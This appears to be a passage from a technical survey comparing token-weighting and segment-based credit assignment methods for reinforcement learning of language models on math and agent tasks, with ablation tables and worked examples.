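The average gains are 7.7, 10.5 and 9.1 points. Much of the gain comes from seed 400, where DAPO did badly. Without that seed, the averages would be about 1, 6 and 6 points. On seed 300, DAPO has the higher MATH500 score. With three pairs of runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the mean difference includes zero on every test. For AIME 2025, the interval runs from about −6 to +24 points.

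The ranking of the runs is better evidence than their average scores. On both AIME tests, all three CreditFilter runs beat DAPO's best run, as do all three runs of a variant that replaces the smooth curve with a plain cut at the top 20% of each response. If the nine runs were interchangeable, the three DAPO runs would come last with a probability of only 1 in 84. Something the two CreditFilter versions share therefore probably helps on AIME, but it may not be the token weights, because both versions also damp easy prompts and return to uniform credit at high entropy.

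### What the controls isolate

Zhao and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to isolate its effect. Each row shows a single run with seed 201.

| Run | Damping of easy prompts | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreditFilter | yes | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| DAPO | no | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Random rank | yes | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| Reversed rank | yes | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
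| Rank across the batch | yes | 82.6 | 26.4 | 19.4 |
| Top 20% of each response | yes | 85.4 | 38.0 | 28.0 |
| Curve twice as wide | yes | 72.2 | 21.8 | 19.0 |
| Damping without token weights | yes | 71.3 | 16.8 | 13.8 |
| Token weights without damping | no | 79.2 | 30.4 | 22.8 |
| 80/20 rule, cut per batch | no | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| 80/20 rule, cut per response | no | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |

The random-rank run gives each response the same set of weights as CreditFilter but shuffles them among the tokens. CreditFilter scores 2.7, 8.3 and 6.0 points higher, and these gaps isolate the value of ordering tokens by entropy. The reversed-rank run gives the largest weights to the most confident tokens and scores well below DAPO. Together the two runs suggest that the entropy order matters and that it is better to give the largest weights to the most uncertain tokens, as CreditFilter does, at least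 when the same order applies to successes and failures.

Random rank also beats DAPO, by 1.9, 1.1 and 4.0 points. This gain can't be attributed to sparse updates alone, because DAPO also lacks the damping and the fallback to uniform credit. The run with damping but no token weights is a closer match for the random run. Shuffled weights average about 0.2 at every position, so the expected update points in the same direction as with uniform weights, and a constant change of scale does not affect the Adam optimiser's updates. Yet the random run scored 14, 9 and 8 points higher. The remaining differences are extra noise, gradient clipping, and the fallback, which raises the random run's weights when entropy is high. Any of these may matter more than expected, or two single runs may differ that much by luck. Either way, a gap of a few points between two rows of this table means little.

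Ranking tokens across the batch keeps the entropy order but lets credit move between responses. This lowered scores by 5.0, 7.4 and 8.3 points, to about the level of DAPO and the random rank. The runs in the last two rows of the table test the same idea without damping or fallback. Both keep 20% of tokens by entropy and differ only in whether the cut applies to the whole batch or to each response. The per-response cut scored 8.4, 12.9 and 11.4 points higher. The batch cut scored below DAPO on all three tests, while the per-response cut scored 8 or 9 points above DAPO on AIME and half a point below it on MATH500.

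Another run by Zhao and colleagues weakens this apparently strong support for comparing tokens within a response. They trained a model with the 80/20 mask using the script its inventors released, which applies the cutoff across batches of 32 responses. That run scored 82.7, 30.2 and 23.6, about 9 to 11 points above their own version of the batch cutoff. The script differs from their version in several details, including warm-up steps, weight decay and the policy that supplies the entropies. So the implementation affects the scores nearly as much as the comparison group does.

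The controls give less support to the exact shape of the curve. Over three seeds, the plain top-20% window averaged 81.7, 34.7 and 26.1, compared with 86.0, 32.6 and 25.8 for the smooth curve. The curve has a clearer advantage in output length, since models trained with it generate 17 to 28% fewer tokens and leave fewer answers unfinished. Doubling the curve's width lowered scores by 9 to 15 points, although the wide curve follows the measured forking values about as well as the top-20% window does. Closeness to the forking value therefore doesn't predict which rule trains the better model, which is a problem for a method derived from that value.

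### Longer answers and a larger budget

CreditFilter's responses are longer than DAPO's, so in 400 steps it trained on 6.04 billion tokens, compared with DAPO's 2.87 billion, and took about 145 hours rather than 70 on the same 16 processors. To compare the methods at similar token counts, Zhao and colleagues continued the DAPO run to step 600, but it didn't improve. At about 4.2 billion tokens each, CreditFilter leads by 2.1, 4.3 and 4.6 points, roughly half its lead at equal steps. The random-rank run used about 5 billion tokens and gained much less, so extra training tokens alone don't explain the result.

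When answering questions, CreditFilter's model writes 2.8 to 4.3 times as much as DAPO's before first stating its final answer. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, DAPO's model scores higher on all three tests, and CreditFilter's leads only when the limit is about 8,000 tokens or more. The weights therefore partly teach the model to reason for longer. However, DAPO's model still scores lower on AIME when the extra tokens are used to sample more answers from it. A majority vote over eight of its answers scored 87.4, 30.3 and 21.2 on the three tests, while a single CreditFilter answer scored 87.6, 33.8 and 27.7.

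The 80/20 mask also lengthened responses, by between a quarter and three fifths in the runs of Wang, Yu and colleagues. Yeo and colleagues found longer responses under every entropy rule they tried. To test whether length explains EAPO's advantage, they removed the end of other models' responses and appended "Wait" to make the models continue. On AIME 2024, the best of these extended models reached 15.7% with about 6,200 tokens per response, whereas EAPO reached 20.2% with 5,300. The test rules out only the simplest explanation, that extra tokens alone account for the advantage, because forcing a model to continue isn't the same as training it to use the extra length.

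### The mask and EAPO on four models

Yeo and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment on more models. They trained low-rank adapters (small matrices added to a frozen network) on 12,800 responses, in 100 rounds of 128, compared with about 819,000 responses in each CreditFilter run. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics tests. The capped bonus is Cheng and colleagues' entropy bonus.

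| Starting model | GRPO | 80/20 mask | Capped bonus | EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.5 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 26.8 | 29.7 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4 | 70.2 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 74.3 |

The mask added 3 points on one model and less than half a point on the other three. The pattern was nearly the opposite on eight sets of logic and word puzzles, where the mask beat GRPO by 3.7 points on the 4-billion base model and tied with it on the 8-billion one. With full fine-tuning instead of adapters, the mask fell about 2 points behind GRPO on the 4-billion base model. These results don't fit well with a steady benefit that grows with model size, but the models cover only the lower end of the range where Wang, Yu and colleagues saw that trend.

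EAPO scores highest on every model. It beats GRPO by 6.5 and 7.2 points on the base models, and by 2.0 and 1.0 points on the two models that had already had extensive reasoning training. With full fine-tuning instead of adapters, its lead on the 4-billion-parameter base model was about 5 points. Yeo and colleagues also trained that model with three different seeds. On AIME 2024, GRPO scored 12.8 ± 0.7 and EAPO 20.2 ± 0.7, and EAPO's lead on three other tests was also several times the spread between seeds. These runs vary far less than DAPO's in the CreditFilter experiments, probably because short training with adapters leaves less room for runs to diverge. The result is therefore fairly secure for this set-up, but it has not been tested over longer training.

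### Where to put the blame in a failed response

CreditFilter and the 80/20 mask assign blame for a failure to uncertain tokens, while EAPO and ACPO assign it to confident ones. Researchers report gains from all four rules. Xie and colleagues report that ACPO beat both uniform credit and earlier entropy rules on mathematics and programming tests, including AIME 2025 and HumanEval Pro.

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Yeo and colleagues trained a model with the other group's method or with ACPO. The nearest thing to a direct comparison is a grid of experiments that Yeo and colleagues ran within EAPO. They varied separately whether credit for successes and blame for failures favoured uncertain tokens, confident tokens or neither. Each cell shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, then of Qwen3-8B-Base.

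| Credit in successes | Blame on confident tokens | Equal blame | Blame on uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| On uncertain tokens | 31.0 / 34.0 | 26.7 / 32.1 | 25.4 / 29.8 |
| Equal | 26.1 / 30.6 | 24.5 / 26.8 | 22.9 / 27.5 |
| On confident tokens | 24.0 / 27.8 | 23.1 / 25.3 | 22.6 / 24.6 |

On failures, penalizing confident tokens beat penalizing uncertain ones in all six row comparisons, by 1.4 to 5.6 points. On successes, rewarding uncertain tokens beat rewarding confident ones in all six column comparisons, by 2.8 to 7.0 points. Rewarding uncertain tokens is therefore at least as well supported as penalizing confident ones, and the rival methods treat successes the same way.

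The top right cell distributes credit and blame much as CreditFilter does, and it beats uniform credit by 0.9 and 3.0 points. The per-response 80/20 cut in the CreditFilter experiments also beat uniform credit on AIME. Both groups therefore found that favouring uncertain tokens in both successes and failures can improve on uniform credit. Only Yeo and colleagues tested whether placing the blame on different tokens would work better still.

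EAPO's result may not apply to CreditFilter, because EAPO's weights within a response differ by at most a factor of four, while CreditFilter's differ by a factor of more than a hundred in failed responses. CreditFilter also damps the credit for successes on easy prompts, so failures supply much of the update there. Zhao and colleagues think that blame at uncertain tokens then makes the model less likely to digress. When they removed the damping, the share of answers still unfinished at the length limit rose from between 0 and 4% to between 11 and 16%. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't test where the blame should go, and neither does their reversed-rank run, which moved credit and blame together. The missing experiment would keep CreditFilter's curve for successes and reverse it only for failures.

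The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds when we look at the average update, because credit and blame at a prefix add up to one learning speed, as the derivations showed. On a prompt with a pass rate of 1/4, the policy learns fastest where it is uncertain, both under EAPO and under a rule that blames uncertain tokens. The two methods differ mainly on easy prompts, where EAPO's two preferences nearly cancel.

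This doesn't fully explain the grid, however. If we ignore the division by the response mean, EAPO and its exact opposite in the bottom right cell have the same learning speed at every prefix when the pass rate is 1/2, but their scores differ by 8 and 9 points. Hard prompts may account for the difference, since EAPO learns faster at uncertain prefixes on those prompts. The division by the response mean, shared parameters or the noise of individual updates could also contribute, but we can't tell from the grid how much each one matters.

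Yeo and colleagues looked more directly for the intended mechanism. They used a language model to label solution strategies and counted how often a trained model failed by repeating a strategy with which the original model had confidently failed. The rate was 34.0% after GRPO, 36.1% after the 80/20 mask and 23.6% after EAPO. Some of the fall reflects EAPO's higher accuracy. RLRT, a method that compares the model with a copy that has seen privileged information, also lowered the rate, to 29.3%, while penalizing all tokens in a failure equally. Penalizing confident tokens more is therefore not the only way to reduce repeated failures, though it went with the largest reduction.

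### Surprisal in place of entropy

Yeo and colleagues also replaced entropy with surprisal in EAPO and changed nothing else. The training reward began to fall after a few steps and eventually reached zero. They saw a similar collapse when they reproduced A3PO, an earlier method that selects tokens by their sampled probability. They attribute this to rare tokens, which can have high surprisal even where the policy is confident, so an unlikely draw is weighted as if the policy had been uncertain.

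The average update suggests a further reason. Suppose a prompt has a pass rate of 1/4, and at some prefix the policy can choose a likely token with a rescaled surprisal of 0 or a rare one with 1. Neither affects the answer. Before the division by the response mean, their average credits are

likely token: 0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58 = 0

rare token: 0.25 × 1.73 × 4 − 0.75 × 0.58 / 4 = 1.62

Training therefore favours the rare token even though that token has no effect on the answer. Weighting by surprisal alone pushes in no fixed direction overall, but EAPO treats success and failure in opposite ways, so it consistently favours rare tokens, which gain the most from success and lose the least from failure. Weights based on the model's own uncertainty thus encourage more uncertainty, and enough of this would make the text incoherent. Weighting by entropy removes the effect because both tokens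 get the same weight. The collapse fits this explanation, but noisy updates could also have caused it.

STARE also uses surprisal. In the reproduction by Zhao and colleagues, it scored 82.4, 18.9 and 15.6, below DAPO on all three benchmarks. This is not a clear second test of surprisal weighting, because STARE applies its weights only when entropy is low. In that run, this happened between steps 10 and 39, and the rest of the training was ordinary DAPO.

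### EMPG on agent tasks

EMPG gives more weight to confident steps in both successes and failures, so from the grid we would expect it to help little. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested it on agents instead of single mathematical answers. In ALFWorld an agent carries out household tasks in a text world, and in WebShop it buys a product that fits a description. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds, without and with EMPG.

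| Model and base method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 65.6 → 73.7 | 58.2 → 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, DAPO | 80.8 → 88.1 | 73.2 → 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 74.8 → 78.5 | 65.6 → 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DAPO | 90.0 → 91.6 | 79.6 → 82.7 |

All eight differences are positive, although the results table does not show how much results vary between seeds. The averages combine large gains and losses on individual task types. For example, with GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, EMPG raised success on one type of household task from 43.7 to 75.2% and lowered it on another from 88.1 to 74.8%.

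A third experiment tested EMPG's two parts separately. On a set of search tasks with a 32-billion-parameter model, DAPO alone averaged 62.0. Scaling the advantage by confidence raised this to 63.7, adding the bonus for a confident next step instead raised it to 64.2, and using both gave 65.3. The bonus is the part that contains a self-referential incentive, so in this case the incentive accompanied a higher score. The bonus helped most on tasks like those in training (63.5 to 66.1), while the scaling helped most on unfamiliar ones (59.8 to 63.7). These are single scores, and differences of this size could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

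A later evaluation was less favourable. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3-4B model examples of successful behaviour, then trained it with several methods, tuning each until training was stable. Compared with GRPO, EMPG raised success on WebShop from 57.7 to 64.3%, but lowered it on ALFWorld from 62.4 to 57.9% and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 83.9 to 79.2%. Its average score across the three tasks was within 0.1 of GRPO's. EMPG had originally gained most on ALFWorld. The drop there is more a failure to generalise than a failed replication, because the model and starting point were different.

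Other design choices mattered more in those tests. Clipping whole responses instead of single tokens raised success on ALFWorld to 78.6%. SAPO, the smooth-clipping method that ACPO builds on, reached only 25.2% because its training collapsed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues traced the collapse mainly to failed responses that the updates had already made much less likely, and dropping those responses raised success to 76.9%. They also sorted the training data by outcome, change in probability and entropy, and found that entropy had the least to do with the collapse. SAPO did far better on mathematics, so ACPO may not have the same problem. But ACPO differs from GRPO in both its clipping and its token weights, so only a comparison with SAPO isolates the effect of the weights.

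### One model in three studies

Three of the studies trained Qwen3-8B-Base on math problems from the same collection, so their results can be roughly compared. Each cell gives the scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and the CreditFilter row uses the first seed.

| Study | Uniform credit | 80/20 mask | The study's new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yu and colleagues | 33.3 / 25.4 | 34.6 / 26.3 | the mask itself |
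| Zhao and colleagues | 24.4 / 17.7 | 30.2 / 23.6 | CreditFilter: 33.8 / 27.7 |
| Yeo and colleagues | 15.4 / 13.4 | 17.2 / 15.1 | EAPO: 24.1 / 19.3 |

Scores for uniform credit on AIME 2024 differ by 18 points across these comparisons, more than any weighting rule gained over its own baseline. Wang, Yu and colleagues reached 33.3 with uniform credit and 512 problems per step. CreditFilter averaged about the same over three seeds with 128 problems per step. The evaluations also differ, because the 33.3 comes from the best checkpoint and CreditFilter's score is an average of three late ones. Even so, some of the gain from token weights may come from fixing a weakness that larger batches would also fix. Testing CreditFilter or EAPO against the strongest uniform baseline would show whether it does.

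Within each row, the mask beats uniform credit by 1 to 6 points, and the newer rules beat the mask by 4 to 7. This agreement is some evidence for that ranking, although the batch cut that Zhao and colleagues wrote themselves lost to DAPO. We can't tell from these results whether CreditFilter or EAPO is better. EAPO gains more over the mask on AIME 2024, and the two gains are level on AIME 2025, but EAPO started from a much weaker model, and a difference of 3 points amounts to one problem.

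Nearly all the models come from the Qwen family. The only fully independent exception is Olmo, where the mask gained 0.4 points and EAPO gained 1.0. CreditFilter's settings in particular may not transfer to other models. The measured width of its curve is about 0.07 to 0.11 on Qwen models and 0.27 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and doubling the width on Qwen3-8B-Base lowered scores by 9 to 15 points. None of these runs trained on images. Jin and colleagues found that vision-language models produce confident tokens that depend on the image, which is a reason to expect an entropy cut to discard tokens that the answer depends on.

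## Training comparisons of segments cut at uncertain tokens

Token weights change how strongly the final outcome affects each token, but the outcome is still a single number for the whole response. Segment methods also estimate the chance of success at each cut between segments, and credit the tokens in a segment with the change in that estimate from the segment's start to its end. A sound passage in a failed solution can then earn positive credit. Each estimate takes computation, so these methods use the policy's uncertainty to choose where to cut.

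### From cuts to advantages

With V again as the chance of a correct answer from a given prefix, the basic formula is

segment advantage = V(end) − V(start)

Cutting at uncertain tokens makes sense because a token the policy was nearly sure to sample can barely change V. If the policy gave the sampled token probability p, the token can change V by at most 1 − p, because V before the token already includes the success rate after it, weighted by p. A token with a probability of 0.99 therefore moves V by at most one percentage point, and estimating V on both sides of it would waste computation. Small changes can still add up, though. Thirty such tokens in a row have a joint probability of 0.74, so together they could move V by up to 26 points.

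For example, a correct response might have ten tokens with entropies of 0.05, 0.90, 0.10, 0.02, 0.60, 0.04, 0.30, 0.08, 0.70 and 0.03 nats. A rule that ends a segment at each of the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy cuts after tokens 2, 5 and 9. Suppose V is 0.25 at the start, 0.40 after token 2, 0.30 after token 5, 0.50 after token 7, 0.75 after token 9 and 1 at the end. If only the entropy of token 7 changes, from 0.30 to 0.80, the rule cuts after tokens 2, 7 and 9 instead.

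| Tokens | Advantage with cuts after 2, 5 and 9 | Advantage with cuts after 2, 7 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 3–5 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 6–7 | +0.45 | +0.10 |
| 8–9 | +0.45 | +0.25 |
| 10 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

If each segment is counted once, the advantages add up to 0.75 in both cases. This is the final reward minus the starting value, because the values at the cuts in between cancel out. But the advantage of tokens 3 to 5 changes from negative to positive, even though the policy wrote them before it reached token 7.

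### Counting unlikely tokens

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, mark every sampled token whose probability was below a threshold and end a segment after every fifth marked token. Their cuts depend on surprisal, not entropy. To estimate V at a cut, they sample nine completions from the policy. The standard error of the difference between two estimates can reach 0.24, so a single segment's estimated advantage is noisy, although it is right on average.

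A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, reached 56.7% accuracy with segments cut at unlikely tokens, compared with 45.7% with GRPO. Cutting after every second unlikely token worked slightly better than after every fifth, and much better than after every hundredth. Cuts at unlikely tokens also led to higher accuracy than cuts at line breaks or at fixed token counts, even though they required the fewest continuations.

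The method also uses a mask that gives the segment's advantage only to the unlikely tokens in it. Without the mask, accuracy fell to 55.0%. Adding the mask to GRPO without segments raised accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%. Choosing which tokens to train on therefore achieved most of the gain without any estimate of V, and the gains from the two components largely overlap.

For long responses, Guo and colleagues switch to a tree of continuations with segments of equal length. This version still uses the mask, but it doesn't use uncertainty to place the cuts. On MATH500, it scored 73.6% to GRPO's 62.0% with a limit of 2,000 tokens, but the gap narrowed to 84.8% against 84.0% with a limit of 32,000.

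### Cutting at the top 30% by entropy

In *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) end a segment at every token whose entropy is in the top 30% for its response. (Their method shares the abbreviation SAPO with the smooth-clipping method behind ACPO.) They describe the segments as coherent reasoning steps, but with that many cuts the average segment is only about three tokens long. A critic estimates V at the cuts, and the method clips the average change in token probability over a segment instead of clipping each token's change separately.

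They compared four ways of cutting segments by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on geometry problems from Geo3K. The table also includes their scores for the untrained model and for GRPO.

| Training | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.60 | 39.15 | 30.58 |
| GRPO | 51.58 | 45.86 | 44.80 |
| Cuts at newlines | 41.60 | 46.09 | 42.13 |
| Cuts at prompted steps | 41.60 | 48.10 | 42.77 |
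| Cuts by token probability | 44.43 | 44.97 | 41.62 |
| Cuts by entropy | 52.75 | 47.30 | 45.81 |

Entropy cuts scored clearly highest on Geo3K and led by at least 3 points on MathVerse. On LogicVista, the model did best when it was prompted to write numbered steps and the cuts followed them, but only by about four questions. Two of the rules left the model slightly worse on Geo3K than before training, even though it had been practising that kind of problem. Those runs may have trained badly. On four broader tests, entropy cuts averaged 72.4, compared with 71.8 for prompted steps, 71.3 for the other two rules and 71.2 for the model before training.

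The comparison changes both the position and the length of the segments. Newlines and numbered steps produce far fewer cuts than uncertain tokens, which produce about one every three tokens. The comparison doesn't include random cuts at the same density, which would separate the two effects. Accuracy on Geo3K rose as the share of tokens used as cuts increased from 10% to 30%, then gradually declined at higher shares. This sweep used the Geo3K test set, so the score of 52.75 is the best of several settings on that test.

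Much of the method's lead over GRPO depends on its clipping. When Gao and colleagues kept the entropy cuts but clipped token by token, the scores fell to 47.92, 44.07 and 43.91, below GRPO on all three tests.

The position of a cut also matters less than the basic formula suggests, because they compute each segment's advantage by adding the value changes of all later segments to its own, with a further 1% discount per segment. In the ten-token example, tokens 3 to 5 receive an advantage of about 0.59 under either set of cuts. This advantage is close to the final reward minus V at the segment's start, so it hardly depends on where the segment ends.

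Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) scored 24 points lower than the segment method on Geo3K with a 3-billion-parameter model, but the two methods discount differently, which complicates the comparison. The PPO baseline discounts by 5% per token, so only 0.6% of a correction at the last token reaches a token 100 tokens from the end. With the segment method's discount of 1% per three-token segment, about 74% reaches it. A PPO variant with a 1% discount per token, among other changes, scored 13 points higher than the PPO baseline.

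### Where the critic's estimate jumps

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the value tends to change at uncertain tokens. They froze the policy so that the critic could become accurate, then counted large jumps in the critic's estimate from one token to the next. Large jumps were more common at high-entropy tokens than at tokens in general, and the difference grew as they raised the entropy threshold.

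Some of this excess is unavoidable, because the limit of 1 − p rules out large changes at confident tokens. A critic's estimate can also jump at the wrong token. If the critic misses an error, its estimate may fall sharply when the model later writes "wait", although the true chance of success fell at the error. The resampling tests on Qwen3-8B-Base are stronger evidence because they measured success directly.

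Jumps became more concentrated at uncertain tokens during training, though the rank correlation with training time was only 0.15. This is weak evidence against the idea that a well-trained policy is uncertain only where the choice of token doesn't affect the outcome.

### Do the cuts need to be at uncertain tokens?

Several other experiments replaced uncertainty with a cruder rule and kept the rest of the method. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the high-entropy positions in a response to a fixed number of cuts, which gives 8 segments for small models and 16 for a larger one. At each cut, it forces the model to answer within 16 tokens and records how often the answer is right. Compared with GRPO, SHAPE raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 2.6 to 3.8 points and shortened responses by 23 to 32%. Without the entropy-based cuts, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only from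 37.1% to 36.8%, a difference of three correct answers out of 960.

*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) adds segments to PPO and places the cuts according to the model's own token probabilities. On a 4-billion-parameter model, versions with cuts every 200 tokens or at newlines also improved faster than ordinary PPO. In contrast, Wang, Zhu and colleagues report in *GRPO-VPS* (2026) that cutting by entropy works better than cutting after a fixed number of tokens. They credit each segment with how much it raises the model's probability of the correct answer. Their full method beat GRPO by 2.6 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 1.1 points on a 7-billion-parameter one.

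The random control comes from Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration*. Their method, ROSE, generates a response, goes back to the position with the highest semantic entropy, and generates a new continuation from there. Repeating this produces a tree. The value of a branch point is the average reward of the responses that pass through it, and a segment's advantage is the change in value between branch points.

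Semantic entropy multiplies token entropy by a measure of how much the likely next tokens differ in meaning, judged from their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model). This is meant to avoid branching at synonyms. The printed formula can't be quite right, because its second factor is never positive, so the product would be highest where the policy is certain. Adding 1 to that factor would fix this. The factor would then equal the fork probability for unrelated tokens and fall towards zero for near-synonyms.

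The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved at least once in eight attempts, averaged over four tests. The score for each test is the model's best during training.

| Branch points | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.94 | 48.05 | 49.02 |
| Highest token entropy | 30.26 | 48.91 | 49.26 |
| Highest semantic entropy | 31.67 | 51.24 | 55.75 |

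One AIME problem is worth 0.83 points in these averages, so token entropy beat random branching by about one problem at most. Semantic entropy did clearly better on the largest model. This fits the resampling evidence that entropy alone doesn't distinguish a choice of method from a choice of wording. Keeping the semantic tree but using GRPO's uniform credit lowered the scores by 1.2 to 3.4 points, so segment credit also contributed to the gains.

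The evidence for assigning credit by segment is stronger than the evidence for cutting segments at uncertain tokens. Only Gao and colleagues found a large benefit from using entropy to choose the cuts, and it appeared mainly on one test.

### Crediting confident segments

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration*, use uncertain tokens to mark off the confident text between them. Their method, LESS, sets an entropy threshold within each response and treats every run of at least five tokens below it as a segment. It doesn't estimate V. Instead, it checks which other responses to the same prompt contain the same segment:

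found only in correct responses: A × share of correct responses that contain it

found only in wrong responses: A × share of wrong responses that contain it

found in both: 0

Uncertain tokens keep the full advantage A. Shorter confident runs get A divided by the number of responses with the same outcome. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, and each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A confident segment that appears in both correct responses and no wrong one gets +1.73, and one that appears in a single correct response gets +0.87. A segment that appears in three of the six wrong responses gets −0.29. The factor multiplying A never exceeds 1, so the method amplifies good segments, as Chen and colleagues say it does, only relative to other confident text.

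Their motivation was that correct responses share more confident segments on benchmarks where the model is more accurate (correlation 0.94). Easy problems would produce this pattern anyway, because they leave less room for different solutions. The training results are more informative, and the table gives them as average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Model | GRPO | 80/20 mask | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
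| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.8 | 38.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.9 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.9 |

LESS beats the mask by 1.1 to 2.5 points, so confident text seems worth training on if the outcomes of other responses are used to help sort it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a minimum segment length of three tokens made accuracy fluctuate, and a minimum of seven slowed learning. Chen and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 models.

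LESS compares segments across responses, so credit can depend on wording. If the two correct responses in the example state the same step in different words, each version gets +0.87 instead of +1.73. A step that also appears in a wrong response gets nothing, but a paraphrase that appears in no wrong response would get +0.87. Changes in entropy can also affect credit. A more uncertain passage later in a response raises that response's threshold, which can merge two segments into a longer one that no longer matches anything.

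### Can the policy gain by moving a boundary?

In the ten-token example, the policy's uncertainty at one token changed the credit for others. Training might then favour uncertainty that puts the cuts where they increase credit. The table summarises what each method rewards.

| Method | Do the cuts depend on later text? | Credit for a segment | Do the credits telescope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, every fifth unlikely token | no | change in V | yes |
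| Gao and colleagues | yes | change in V plus discounted later changes | the changes do, the credits overlap |
| Zhao, Ren and colleagues | yes | change in average reward, reduced for long correct responses | only before the length adjustment |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | yes | response's advantage plus 1.2 × change in the probability of the right answer | only the second part |
| Ai and colleagues | yes | outcome plus 0.3 × discounted change in forced-answer success | no |
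| Chen and colleagues | yes | a fraction of the response's advantage | no |

Telescoping means that the policy can't raise the total by moving the cuts. But training doesn't act on the total, because each token receives only its own segment's credit. What protects a method is that each cut depends only on the text up to that cut. Since the true chance of success stays constant on average as the policy writes, V at the next cut averages Q(a) after the policy picks token a, wherever that cut falls. The average credit for the token is

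Q(a) − V(start)

V(start) is a baseline because the start of the segment is already fixed. The average update therefore points in the same direction as with uniform credit, and moving the next cut has no benefit. Guo and colleagues' rule also fixes the start in advance, because it counts unlikely tokens from the beginning. Their mask, like other weights based on the sampled token, brings back a small self-referential term. This term favours unlikely tokens when V has risen since the start of the segment and disfavours them when V has fallen.

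A top-k% cut fails the condition because a token's rank depends on text that the policy has yet to write. Suppose the policy chooses between X and Y, and the chance of success is 0.5 after either one. X is followed by a mildly uncertain token and then a decisive step, which changes the chance to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. If the step goes well, later tokens have low uncertainty, so the mildly uncertain token ranks in the top 30% and X's segment ends there, at 0.5. If the step goes badly, later tokens have high uncertainty, so the mildly uncertain token falls outside the top 30% and X's segment continues past the decisive step, to 0.1. With the basic formula, X gets a credit of 0 in the first case and −0.4 in the second, or −0.2 on average. If no such step follows Y, its average credit is 0, so training favours Y although the two are equally good.

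The example exaggerates by making the cut depend entirely on the outcome, but wrong responses do tend to become more uncertain after an error. Because the model's own uncertainty determines the cuts, training gives it an incentive to avoid text in which an error would make it more uncertain. This incentive should be weak in the method of Gao and colleagues, because their credits barely depend on where a segment ends.

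SHAPE and GRPO-VPS have another weakness, which is that they measure how well the model would do if it had to answer immediately, rather than V. Suppose the model has set up an equation correctly and needs 20 more tokens to solve it. Its true chance of success may be 0.9 before and after those tokens, while its forced-answer success rises from 1/8 to 7/8. In SHAPE, a segment that starts at 1/8 earns about 0.2 more if it ends just after this rise than if it ends just before. The model could earn this bonus without improving its answer by shifting its uncertainty so that the cut falls later. The best place for the cut depends on the problem, so this incentive doesn't consistently push entropy up or down.

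SHAPE also multiplies the success rate at the end of a segment by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment gets longer. When Ai and colleagues let the factor fall to 0.7, training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to real progress earning negative credit. With a factor of 0.7, for example, a rise from 5/8 to 7/8 scores −0.013. But the success rate at the start of a segment acts largely as a baseline, so the sign of the credit matters little on average. The stronger pressure to end segments early is a more likely cause.

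Ai and colleagues similarly criticize MRT, an earlier method that cuts at delimiters such as newlines. MRT gives a segment extra credit for eventual success if the segment began from a poor position. They argue that this encourages the model to enter bad positions and then recover from them, and they show that drops in forced-answer success became erratic late in MRT's training. But under the formula they give, each token gets only its own segment's credit, so the starting position is a baseline and earlier tokens earn nothing from the later bonus. The incentive would exist if training passed later bonuses back to earlier tokens. (They also describe these bonuses as telescoping, but the intermediate values don't cancel when the bonuses are added up.)

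*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a judge propose an important segment instead of using uncertainty to choose one, then estimates the segment's advantage from fresh continuations started before and after it. If the judge reads the whole attempt first, its choice can still depend on later text, including how the attempt turned out.

A model has a more direct incentive to move boundaries when the reward for the whole response depends on them. In *Break the Block*, Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2026) train diffusion language models, which write the tokens in a block in parallel, to mark the end of each block themselves. The reward rises with the share of blocks that are less uncertain than the one before. It also rises with the number of blocks up to a target, beyond which more blocks add nothing to that part of the reward. Jiang and colleagues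 set the target to avoid too many markers.

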